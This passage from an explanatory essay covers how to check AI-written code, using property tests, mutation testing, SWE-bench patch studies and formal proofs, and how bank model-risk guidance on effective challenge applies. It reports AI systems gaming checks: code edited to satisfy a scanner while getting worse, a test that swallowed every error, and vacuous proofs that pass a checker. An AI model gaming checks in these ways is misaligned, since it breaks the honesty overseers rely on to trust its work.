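        path = file_path("alice", name)
    except PermissionError:
        return  # refusing a name is allowed
    assert path.resolve().is_relative_to(ALICE)
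```

The test joins the pieces with slashes to form names such as `../bob/report.pdf`. An empty piece at the start makes a name that begins with a slash, which was the function's second hole. A bare `..` is enough to make the original function break the rule, and none of the three faulty repairs from MITRE's list stops it.

The result depends heavily on which names the tool generates. If it made each name from twenty random characters, chosen from lower-case letters, dots and slashes, only about one name in 22,000 would begin with `../`, and Hypothesis tries 100 names by default. Even the better generator above would miss the bug in a repair that works out the real path but still lets Alice into `/srv/files/alice2`, because none of the generator's pieces is `alice2`.

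Maaz and colleagues had an AI agent read the documentation of over 100 popular Python packages, work out what rules the code should obey, and test them. It found that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that contains only positive ones. The bug was real, but the agent's proposed fix was wrong, so the researchers wrote their own. They checked 50 of the agent's 984 bug reports by hand and judged 56% of those valid. The agent later reported that a date library put Easter on days other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function handles different calendars. A failing property test can therefore mean that the rule is wrong rather than the code, and sometimes only the maintainers can tell which.

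A rule can also be too weak. Maaz and colleagues illustrate the method with a test that checks whether each number in a sorting function's result is at least as large as the one before. A function that always returned an empty list would pass. The test also needs to check that the result contains the same numbers as the input.

### Crashes, second versions and suspicious patterns

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Testers don't have to work out the right answer for each input, because a crash is almost always a fault. But the file function returns Bob's salaries without crashing, so a fuzzer would miss this fault unless someone had added the rule about folders. Fuzzers can also miss crashes that need an unusual combination of inputs. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities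 in open-source projects that had already been through decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing.

A second implementation of the same program can supply an expected answer for any input. This is especially useful when an AI rewrites old code, because a programmer can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the two versions may share a mistake, as many of Ron's missile programs did. For example, a faithful rewrite of the file function would agree with the original on `../bob/salaries.pdf`, so comparing them would not reveal any mistake the original makes on that input.

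*Static analysis*, the method behind scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep, covers parts of the program that no test runs. A scanner might mark a file name as untrusted because it comes from a user, follow it through the program, and warn if it reaches a file operation without passing a recognised check. But it can look only for the risks and checks that someone has described to it.

A clean scan is also weaker evidence of good code if an AI has been editing the code to satisfy the scanner. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, repeatedly gave AI models a scanner's warnings about their code and asked them to improve it. The number of warnings fell, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested.

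### When wrong patches pass

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems reported to Python projects such as Django. An AI writes a patch for each problem, and the patch counts as a solution if it passes the benchmark's tests. By September 2026 the leading system had reached 97%, according to Kadam. But the tests come from the pull requests in which programmers originally fixed the problems. Those programmers only needed to check their own fix, not to distinguish every correct fix from every wrong one.

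*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to strengthen these tests. The model first wrote extra tests for each problem, then extended them to run relevant lines of code they had missed. Next it wrote *mutants*, versions of the official repair with a subtle fault, and added tests to reject any mutant that still passed. The mutants helped much more than covering extra lines, because a test can run a faulty line without checking what it did. The first extra tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 of the 500 problems. Covering more lines raised this to 198, and adding tests against mutants raised it to 251.

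The 30 leading agents wrote 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Shen and colleagues counted the published results for all 39 agents and found that the stronger tests had rejected 2,682 of 14,446 passing patches (18.6%).

In one problem, Django had to pass a database password to another program in a form that accepts only text. The original test tried the password `secret`. Twenty-five patches passed it but would have failed on a password stored as a number, which the official repair handles by converting it to text. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention numbers, so it is debatable whether these patches are wrong.

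The stronger tests probably reject some correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 problems and found and corrected 53 sets that required details of the official repair. Excluding those problems would reduce the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of all patches. Shen's recheck also reclassified eight of 60 supposedly wrong patches as correct, mostly because a test required a detail such as a particular message. The one-in-five figure is therefore probably too high, but the original tests clearly let many faulty patches through.

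Maintainers may also reject a patch that passes every test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

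The adjustment is rough. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style, so the fact that half were rejected doesn't mean that half were wrong. The AI also had a single attempt, while a human programmer could have responded to the reviewer's comments. METR doesn't claim that the AI was incapable of producing acceptable patches.

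The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports on a newer benchmark from Cognition, maker of the Devin agent, that assesses whether maintainers would merge a patch. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest tasks, which are not typical of everyday work. Hyrax's headline that 86.6% of AI pull requests fail applies only to those tasks.

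### One author for the code and its tests

An AI that misunderstands a request will probably write the same misunderstanding into its tests. Suppose it makes 100 changes, misreads the request in 10 of them, and makes a simple slip in 10 others. If its tests catch nine of the slips but none of the misreadings, 91 changes pass and 11 of those are wrong. The tests have reduced the share of wrong changes from 20% to 12%, but 10 of the 11 remaining faults are misreadings, so a reviewer should focus on whether each change does what was requested.

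An AI that controls both the code and its tests can make a failing test pass by changing the test. Sometimes this is right, because the test was mistaken. But in one of Maaz's runs, the agent had written a test that caught and ignored every error, including the failure it was meant to report. When the agent noticed this and removed the error handling, the test failed and exposed a real bug.

A reviewer can check a test by deliberately breaking the code, which is called *mutation testing*. In the repaired file function, they could delete the lines that reject paths outside the folder and rerun the tests. The test that requests report.pdf would still pass, so it gives no evidence that the protection works. The property-based test would fail, as it should. It also helps if someone other than the code's author writes the requirements, or if a different AI writes the tests from those requirements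 without seeing the code.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A *formal proof* is an argument in a language so precise that a program, the *proof checker*, can verify every step. It begins with an exact specification and a mathematical model of how the code runs. The argument for the repaired file function is short. The function returns a path only after confirming that the path is inside the folder, so no name can produce a path outside it. This argument covers all 10^29 twenty-character names and longer ones.

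People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof if a program checks the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it thoroughly once and then use it for every proof.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest example so far, a project with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Previously, verifying a single operating-system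 kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic.

OSS-Fuzz tests a library through *entry points*, small programs that pass an input to some of its functions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. But each part of the claim has a limit.

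| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points | Library functions that these programs don't use |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs that do one thing at a time | Faults that arise when several parts run at once |
| A model of Linux on a RISC-V processor | Other processors, and any mistakes in the model |
| Normal exit | Wrong results that don't cause a crash |

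The last row matters most to an approver. An image library that turned every photograph black could meet this specification, and so could a program that returned Bob's salary file.

The proofs concern compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. But RISC-V is relatively simple, and most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of the same general kind for a complete Linux program on x86.

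### A valid proof about the wrong thing

Once a checker has accepted a proof, a reviewer can skip the proof itself and concentrate on what it claims and assumes. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give a small example of how the claim can go wrong. Someone asks for a program that returns the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the result might be:

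```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny can prove that the result meets the specification `MaxCorrect`, as the line beginning `ensures` requires. But `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result is not negative, and the program meets it by always returning 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, it returns 0 instead of the maximum, 7. Some better specifications are also incomplete.

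| What the specification requires of the result | Wrong result it allows for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|
| Not negative | 0 |
| At least as large as every number in the list | 1,000 |
| One of the numbers in the list | 3 |
| One of the numbers in the list, and at least as large as all of them | None |

Even the last version needs the assumption that the list isn't empty, since an empty list has no largest number. Assumptions can be wrong too. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, an AI wrote an assumption that a number *k* was smaller than the count of distinct items in a list. The task also allowed *k* to equal that count. A proof based on the AI's assumption would not have covered that case.

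The rule for the file function has similar weaknesses. A function that refused every request would never return a path outside the folder, so the specification must also require it to return files that are inside. The proof of the repaired function assumes that the user's folder is set correctly. If someone could register with the user name `../../etc`, their "folder" would be `/etc`, and they could read the system's list of accounts without breaking the rule. The proof also assumes that nobody replaces the file with a link to somewhere else after the check but before the function reads it. A reviewer would have to look at the registration page and the server's settings to check these assumptions.

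Vempaty and colleagues also show that a high verification rate can be weak evidence that programs are correct. They ran another team's method for generating Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, on a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained any guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% contained one that referred to a separate specification. For most of the others, Dafny had checked basic matters such as whether the program finishes. The method's inventors had intended to check the results by running tests, so it would be a mistake to read 99.1% as the share of correct programs.

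In Vempaty's own system, every verified program included a promise that referred to its specification, but 11.5% of verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Incomplete specifications are probably the main cause, though faulty tests or mistakes in translating the programs from Dafny could explain some failures. One remedy is to test the specification itself on some right and wrong answers. For the list 5, 3, 7, a specification for the maximum should accept 7 and reject 0, but the faulty `MaxCorrect` accepts both.

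Writing a specification can expose bugs even if nobody completes a proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recounts that the head of Claude Code had Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's software toolkits in a formal language, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. The formal description might differ from the code or omit something that users need.

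Some developers publish the limits of their proofs. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that its cryptography library is only partly verified, and that the documentation for each component lists which modules and properties have proofs. The library also relies on system software that those proofs don't cover. An approver who knows this can check the unproven parts in other ways.

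### Planting known errors

Mutants can measure reviewers as well as tests. An organisation can mix artifacts with known faults into the normal flow of work and count how many its reviewers approve. The share approved is an estimate of *b*, the false acceptance rate, but it is imprecise if the number of planted faults is small. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If reviewers approve a share *p* of *n* planted faults, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

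(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96.

| Planted faults approved | Estimated false acceptance rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

Reviewers who catch all 20 planted faults might still miss one fault in seven. If they instead approve 6 of the 20, their true miss rate is uncertain enough to affect decisions. For example, if 20% of submissions are wrong and reviewers reject 10% of correct work, between 4% and 13% of approvals could be wrong. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many planted faults. Shen's experiment has the same limitation. Opus at high effort accepted 25 of 55 wrong patches, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate from 33% to 58%.

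The interval accounts only for chance, and is valid only if the planted faults resemble natural ones. If they are too obvious, the reviewers will look better than they are. An organisation could instead reintroduce faults it once approved and later discovered, but these have already escaped one review, so they may be unusually hard to spot. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they notice faults have become more common. Someone has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove each one before the work takes effect.

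Under the same assumption, reviewers can use planted faults to estimate roughly how many natural ones remain. If they find 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%, and 35 natural ones, there were probably about 50 natural faults to begin with, and about 15 are still there.

The organisation should plant correct work too, because a reviewer could catch every planted fault by rejecting everything. METR's 47 human patches served this purpose, and its maintainers rejected 32% of them. Some of those rejections may have been justified, since a project's standards can change and a merged patch can still be faulty. But without the human patches, METR would have blamed the AI for every rejection.

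## What is effective challenge, and does it fit work made by AI?

By planting faults, an organisation can learn how often its reviewers approve bad work, but not whom to appoint as reviewers or how to make sure someone acts on their findings. American bank supervisors have published guidance on both matters since 2011, because banks rely on *models* that many of their users can't check. In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate. For example, it might use a loan applicant's income and debts to estimate the chance that they won't repay. *Model risk* is the potential for harm from decisions based on such estimates. The guidance recommends *effective challenge*, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

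### What supervisors asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance together in April 2011. It is usually called SR 11-7, the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The full text, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), gives two main sources of model risk. A model may contain an error, introduced at any point from its design to its computer code, or someone may use a sound model for the wrong purpose, for example on a product it was not designed for.

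SR 11-7 says it draws on "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years", which included the financial crisis of 2008. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, explicitly links the guidance to the crisis, arguing that banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments would lose value together, and that too few independent people had questioned the results. Earlier guidance had concentrated on checking models, while SR 11-7 also covered how banks build, use and govern them.

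According to SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". Reviewers have stronger incentives to object if they work separately from the developers and if the bank's pay and culture support them. They need the technical knowledge to analyse the model and enough influence to get problems fixed. That influence comes from formal authority, stature in the organisation and the support of senior managers.

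On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for reviewers with "appropriate expertise", "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". It replaces incentives with independence and no longer mentions pay or culture. This is a loss, because an independent reviewer who has no reason to approve a bad model may still have little reason to search hard for its faults.

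Review stops a faulty model only if the reviewer notices the fault, reports it and gets someone to act. Let *e*, *i* and *s* be the chances that each step succeeds once the previous one has. The false acceptance rate is then

*b* = 1 − *e* × *i* × *s*.

If each of the three chances is 90%, 27% of faulty models get through. That rises to 76% if any one of them drops to 30%, so hiring better experts achieves little when managers ignore them.

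| What the reviewer lacks | What happens to the fault | What the organisation has on file |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The reviewer doesn't notice it | An approval |
| Independence | The reviewer notices it but plays it down | An approval, perhaps with a minor comment |
| Standing | The reviewer reports it and managers go ahead anyway | An objection to a model that is already in use |

An organisation that plants faults and counts only how many its reviewers report would miss the problem in the last row.

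SR 11-7 also explains why a bank can't rely only on a model's users to challenge it. Users know the business and may ask good questions, but they tend to look only at the parts that affect their own results, and they are less likely to question an estimate that benefits them. A programmer who asked an AI for a feature is in a similar position. They will probably notice if report.pdf fails to open, but they have less reason to check whether the feature also opens Bob's salaries.

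### How a bank validates a model

*Validation* is the work of checking whether a model performs as expected, and both versions of the guidance divide it into three parts.

Validators assess *conceptual soundness* by examining the model's design, assumptions and data. For a loan model, they might ask whether the data include only people the bank accepted, since rejected applicants might have behaved differently. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's estimates with what actually happened. Suppose the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default within a year, but 320 did. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 28, so the validators should find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has deteriorated. *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still suits its purpose as customers, products and markets change.

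The same questions apply to the file function. Reviewers assessing its conceptual soundness would ask, among other things, what it must never do. For outcomes analysis, they would check which files it had returned. For monitoring, they would check whether a new page let users type in file names that the program used to choose.

The 2011 letter called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 lets the timing vary. When validators can't work through a model's theory, SR 26-2 also lets them measure which inputs drive its results or compare it with other models. Banks normally validate a model before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start using it earlier if it tells those affected about the limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use.

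### JPMorgan's missing factor of two

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and a task force of the bank's managers each published a report in 2013 describing how the bank came to approve a faulty model.

The model calculated *value at risk*, here the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days. In January 2012, the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit. At the end of that month, it switched to a new model, and its value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the switch ended the breach and let the traders take much more risk. In May, the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's first-quarter average from $67 million to $129 million.

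The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. The task force found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as intended.

| | Formula | Result if the rate rises from 100 to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2) | 9.5% |
| In the spreadsheet | (new − old) / (new + old) | 4.8% |

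The second formula looks reasonable, but it halves every change. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but it couldn't tell how much this had lowered the value at risk. Other causes may therefore have contributed to the fall from $132 million to $66 million.

Outcomes analysis is good at detecting an error of this size. If daily results follow a bell curve and the reported value at risk is half the true one, losses will exceed it on about 21% of days instead of 5%, or about 12 such losses in 60 trading days instead of 3. But JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was responsible for approving models, required only limited back-testing (comparing a model's estimates with past results).

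On paper, the bank had effective challenge. The review group was separate from the investment office, and its members noticed that the manual process was prone to error. But they concentrated on the method and on test results that the office had supplied. The office also pressed them to finish, and the task force found some evidence that they hurried and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws. They approved the model with a plan for the office to automate the spreadsheets, and nobody checked whether it had done so.

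SR 11-7 was almost ten months old at the time, but the guidance alone did not prevent the failure. Supervisors did not step in either. The Senate subcommittee criticised the OCC, which had helped write SR 11-7, for failing to question a model that made the portfolio look so much safer.

### What the American guidance covers now

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to data to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as calculations in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software that isn't based on such theories. JPMorgan's model would still qualify because it was a statistical method, even though it ran on spreadsheets. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which can take actions. The footnote says banks' own risk management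 should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller ones with unusual exposure to model risk. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. The agencies can still act against legal violations and against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly.

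SR 11-7 was also formally only guidance, but it was more demanding in tone and told all banks to make their policies consistent with its principles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) that SR 11-7 counted as a rule under that act. The act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, so this finding did not make SR 11-7 enforceable against banks. The change in 2026 may still weaken reviewers inside banks, because they can no longer warn a manager that ignoring the guidance will itself bring criticism from supervisors.

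A credit model that an AI coded should still fall under SR 26-2, because the definition depends on what the method does, not on who wrote it. The footnote excludes generative AI models, and a statistical formula isn't one even if an AI wrote its code. The agencies haven't addressed this case directly, but the text seems clear enough to apply to the following examples.

| Artifact or tool | Does it fall under SR 26-2? |
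|---|---|
| A statistical credit model that an AI coded | Yes, if it is complex enough to count as a model |
| The AI that coded it | No, because it is generative AI |
| A chatbot that reads applications and estimates the chance of default itself | No, for the same reason |
| The file function | No, because no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it |

A bank that follows the guidance would therefore subject the credit model to effective challenge. SR 26-2 would not apply to the bank's website code, even if the same AI wrote it and it exposed every customer's documents.

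In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. By June, however, examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

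On November 4, the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for artificial intelligence.) The framework mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it treats some principles of model risk management as instructive for such systems but lets banks adapt how independent the checks are. The framework creates no new requirements.

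The OCC (2026) states in a footnote that the framework was itself prepared with AI assistance and that the content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". That statement does not show whether the person had the expertise, independence and standing that the agencies ask of banks' reviewers.

### Broader definitions in Britain and Canada

The British and Canadian guidance covers more. SS1/23, from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027.

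| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Results that count | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative results | Any results generated from input data |
| AI | Excludes generative and agentic AI | Makes no such exclusion | Names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model |
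| Rule-based software | Excludes it if no relevant theory underlies it | Asks banks to consider applying relevant parts to important, complex cases | Depends on whether it fits the broad definition |

A chatbot that writes an assessment of a borrower could therefore count as a model in Britain or Canada, but not under SR 26-2. The file function would probably fall outside all three definitions, because it fetches a document and does not estimate or assess anything. An organisation would have to choose to apply effective challenge to ordinary software.

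### When the reviewer knows less than the author

Bank validators often have the same kind of training as the people who build the models. But someone reviewing an AI's work may know less than the AI about the programming language, the relevant law or the statistics, so they may seem to fail the first condition.

Reviewers don't need to know more than the author about everything. Understanding JPMorgan's formula in context required difficult finance, but anyone who tried it with 100 and 110 could have seen that it gave half the intended answer. Reviewers may also know things the author doesn't. The AI that wrote the file function had no information about whether the folders were private, but a company employee who can't program might know.

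That kind of knowledge won't expose every fault. To notice that Django's login page revealed usernames through its response times, a reviewer would have to know about timing attacks. An organisation could bring in a specialist or break the artifact into pieces that its reviewers can understand. If neither is possible, it could follow SR 26-2 and compare the work with something simpler. For a complicated credit model, a validator might build a basic formula from income and debt, then investigate the applicants whose results differ most between the two. Such a comparison can reveal a gross error even if the validator doesn't understand every line, but it would miss a fault that both versions share.

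A challenge also needs someone to answer it. Under SR 11-7, questions should make developers explain and justify their assumptions. But an AI can produce a plausible justification even if it had no such reason when it wrote the code. So reviewers should ask for something they can check, such as the data behind an assumption or an input that would make the program fail.

Expertise is also of little use if reviewers don't apply it, as with the doctors who missed ketoacidosis in Biro's experiment. An organisation that assigns reviewers only by their qualifications could easily get the same result.

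### When both sides use the same AI

Suppose a developer asks an AI to write a credit model, and a validator in another department asks the same AI to write the validation report. The two people are independent on the organisation chart, but if the AI left out rejected applicants when writing the credit model, it may leave them out again when writing the report. AI models tend to repeat their own mistakes, and even different models tend to make the same ones.

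Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, warned in a comment to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that when an AI checker shares models or data with the system it evaluates, effective challenge is lost without anyone noticing. SR 26-2 covers part of this danger in its guidance that banks should consider how several models could fail together because of common assumptions, data or methods. The same reasoning applies to the tools that reviewers use.

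Validators can protect their independence by writing down their tests and expected results before they ask an AI anything. They can also use a different kind of check, such as comparing the credit model's predictions with past defaults. Having different people in charge of development and validation still helps, because the validator can ask questions that the developer had reason to avoid.

An AI reviewer has no bonus or promotion at stake, so it may be freer than an employee from some of the pressures that SR 11-7 describes, but the person who runs it may still face them. A developer could write instructions that favour approval, or repeat the review until the AI approves the work. In Shen's experiment, Opus at high effort accepted 45% of wrong patches. If repeated reviews were independent, a developer who could try three times would get at least one approval for 83% of wrong patches. The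 true figure would be lower because repeated reviews by one model tend to give the same verdict. Even so, the developer should not decide which verdict counts.

### When the deadline favours approval

Reviewers are under pressure to approve changes because everyone notices the delay right away when they reject one, while a fault they approve may do no visible harm for months, or may harm someone else. JPMorgan's reviewers faced this pressure over one important model, and many programmers now face it every day as AI adds to the number of changes awaiting review.

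Software can give reviewers formal authority, as Google's required approvals do. But under SR 11-7, reviewers also need stature and support from senior managers, which software can't provide. If managers judge reviewers only by how quickly they clear the queue, the reviewers may approve doubtful work that they have the power to stop. Similarly, an AI reviewer's automatic block has no influence if the developer can switch it off.

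SR 26-2's exception for urgent needs suggests a compromise. A reviewer who isn't satisfied could let a small group use the artifact, with close monitoring and a deadline for finishing the checks. For the file function, the first group might use only a folder of public documents. But this can fail, as it did at JPMorgan, where the office that received conditional approval never had to prove that it had automated the spreadsheets. It would be safer for the permission to expire automatically unless someone renews it.

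### What vendor models teach

Banks buy many models from companies that keep their code, data or methods secret. The 2011 letter calls for the same validation of these models as of models built in-house. SR 26-2 acknowledges that banks may not get the same information from a vendor, but still advises them to learn what they can about the design and development data, compare the model's results with real outcomes and monitor its performance. It also advises them to document and evaluate any changes they make to adapt the product.

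These rules are the closest precedent for approving something that nobody can fully inspect. They apply most directly to the AI itself, because a bank usually can't examine how a commercial AI model works and the vendor may update it at any time. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, argues that validating such tools before use is nearly impossible because their behaviour and uses keep changing.

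That objection is weaker for the artifacts an AI produces, so effective challenge fits them better than it fits AI models. A code change or a written procedure stays the same until someone edits it, even if the AI that wrote it changes. The organisation also has the complete text, so a reviewer can read it, test it and ask others to repeat the tests.

The vendor rules rely heavily on outcomes, which are better evidence for some artifacts than for others. If a vendor's credit model has made accurate predictions for 10,000 borrowers, it will probably do well on the next 10,000, provided they are similar and the economy doesn't change much. But 10,000 correct answers to ordinary requests are almost no evidence of what the file function will do for an attacker, who chooses the input most likely to break it. Software that people may attack needs security tests or a proof as well as a good record.

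The rules on suppliers may soon change. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a proposal in September, and its *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a longer comment period in November.

### Is it too slow, or only a formality?

The *Regulatory silence* article also argues that banks face risks when they don't use AI. Attackers may already use AI to find vulnerabilities, so a bank that spends months validating its defensive tools could be less safe than one that acts quickly.

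Reviewers should count the cost of delay. Suppose an AI writes a repair for a known vulnerability at a bank, and each day without the repair brings a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, or $10,000 on average. The repair also has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cost $200,000. A five-day review that catches 60% of such faults avoids an average loss of $12,000, but exposes the bank to an average loss of $50,000 while it waits. A one-hour review that catches 40% avoids $8,000 and adds only about $400 of exposure. The bank should do the quick review, install the repair and continue checking afterwards. The cost of delay is a reason to choose a faster form of challenge here, but not for a new feature that could safely wait a week.

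Other critics worry that effective challenge becomes a formality. The earlier American Banker article notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal auditors, but argues that these bodies were built to confirm decisions rather than challenge them. It warns that a bank's AI committee and list of approved tools can give the same false comfort.

The case of JPMorgan's review group supports this worry. SR 11-7's answer is to judge validation partly by what people do about the problems it uncovers. Besides counting rejections, an organisation can list the changes that reviewers caused, and plant faults to see whether reviewers report them and get them fixed.

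It is hard to say how much effective challenge has improved banks' models overall, because a failure such as JPMorgan's can lead to public investigations, while a validator who corrects a formula attracts no attention. The JPMorgan case shows how challenge can fail, but we can't infer from it how often that happens or how the same group would have performed with more time and better evidence.

### Deciding what to review most carefully

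No organisation can challenge everything with equal care, so the guidance calls for more rigorous oversight of models that are more *material*. Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on a model's exposure (how much its results affect the bank's decisions) and its purpose (such as meeting a legal requirement). The OCC's November framework similarly suggests that banks classify AI systems by the possible consequences of failure and by how much the systems can do on their own. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated AI that only helps staff with drafts.

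An organisation can make this more exact by estimating the loss that review would prevent. Let *w* be the chance that an artifact is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that review catches the fault and *h* the hours review takes. The expected loss avoided per hour is

*w* × *d* × *L* / *h*.

The figures below are invented.

| Artifact | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Chance review catches the fault | Hours | Loss avoided per hour |
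|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that returns private files | 20% | $500,000 | 70% | 1 | $70,000 |
| Credit model | 10% | $2,000,000 | 60% | 30 | $4,000 |
| Procedure for departing employees | 30% | $20,000 | 50% | 2 | $1,500 |
| Page of internal statistics | 20% | $500 | 70% | 1 | $70 |

If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, the first three reviews are worthwhile and the last is not. The credit model could cause the largest loss, but a team with one free hour should start with the file function, because that review is short and prevents a lot of harm. With a full week, the team could review both.

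The calculation is only as accurate as its estimates, and it can't distinguish between some very different risks. A 1% chance of losing $10 million and a 50% chance of losing $200,000 both have an expected loss of $100,000, but a small company might survive only the second loss. Reviewers should give extra attention to losses that the organisation couldn't absorb or that would fall on other people.

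Assessing the risk of small artifacts one at a time can also hide a large combined risk. Suppose a bank has 500 minor programs, each with a 2% chance of a fault that costs $1,000. If the faults are independent, the bank should expect to lose about $10,000 and would almost never lose much more than $20,000. If one AI wrote all 500 using the same pattern, they might all be sound or all be wrong. The expected loss is still $10,000, but the bank now has a 2% chance of losing $500,000. A team could reduce this risk by thoroughly reviewing a few programs, since a fault in the shared pattern would show up in any of them.

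An artifact's materiality can also change after approval. SR 26-2 suggests that banks keep track of models they consider immaterial and of the conditions under which those models could become material. If the file function originally returned only lunch menus, a quick look might have been enough, but the company would need to review it again before anyone used it for salaries.

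## What should an approval record contain, and does keeping one help?

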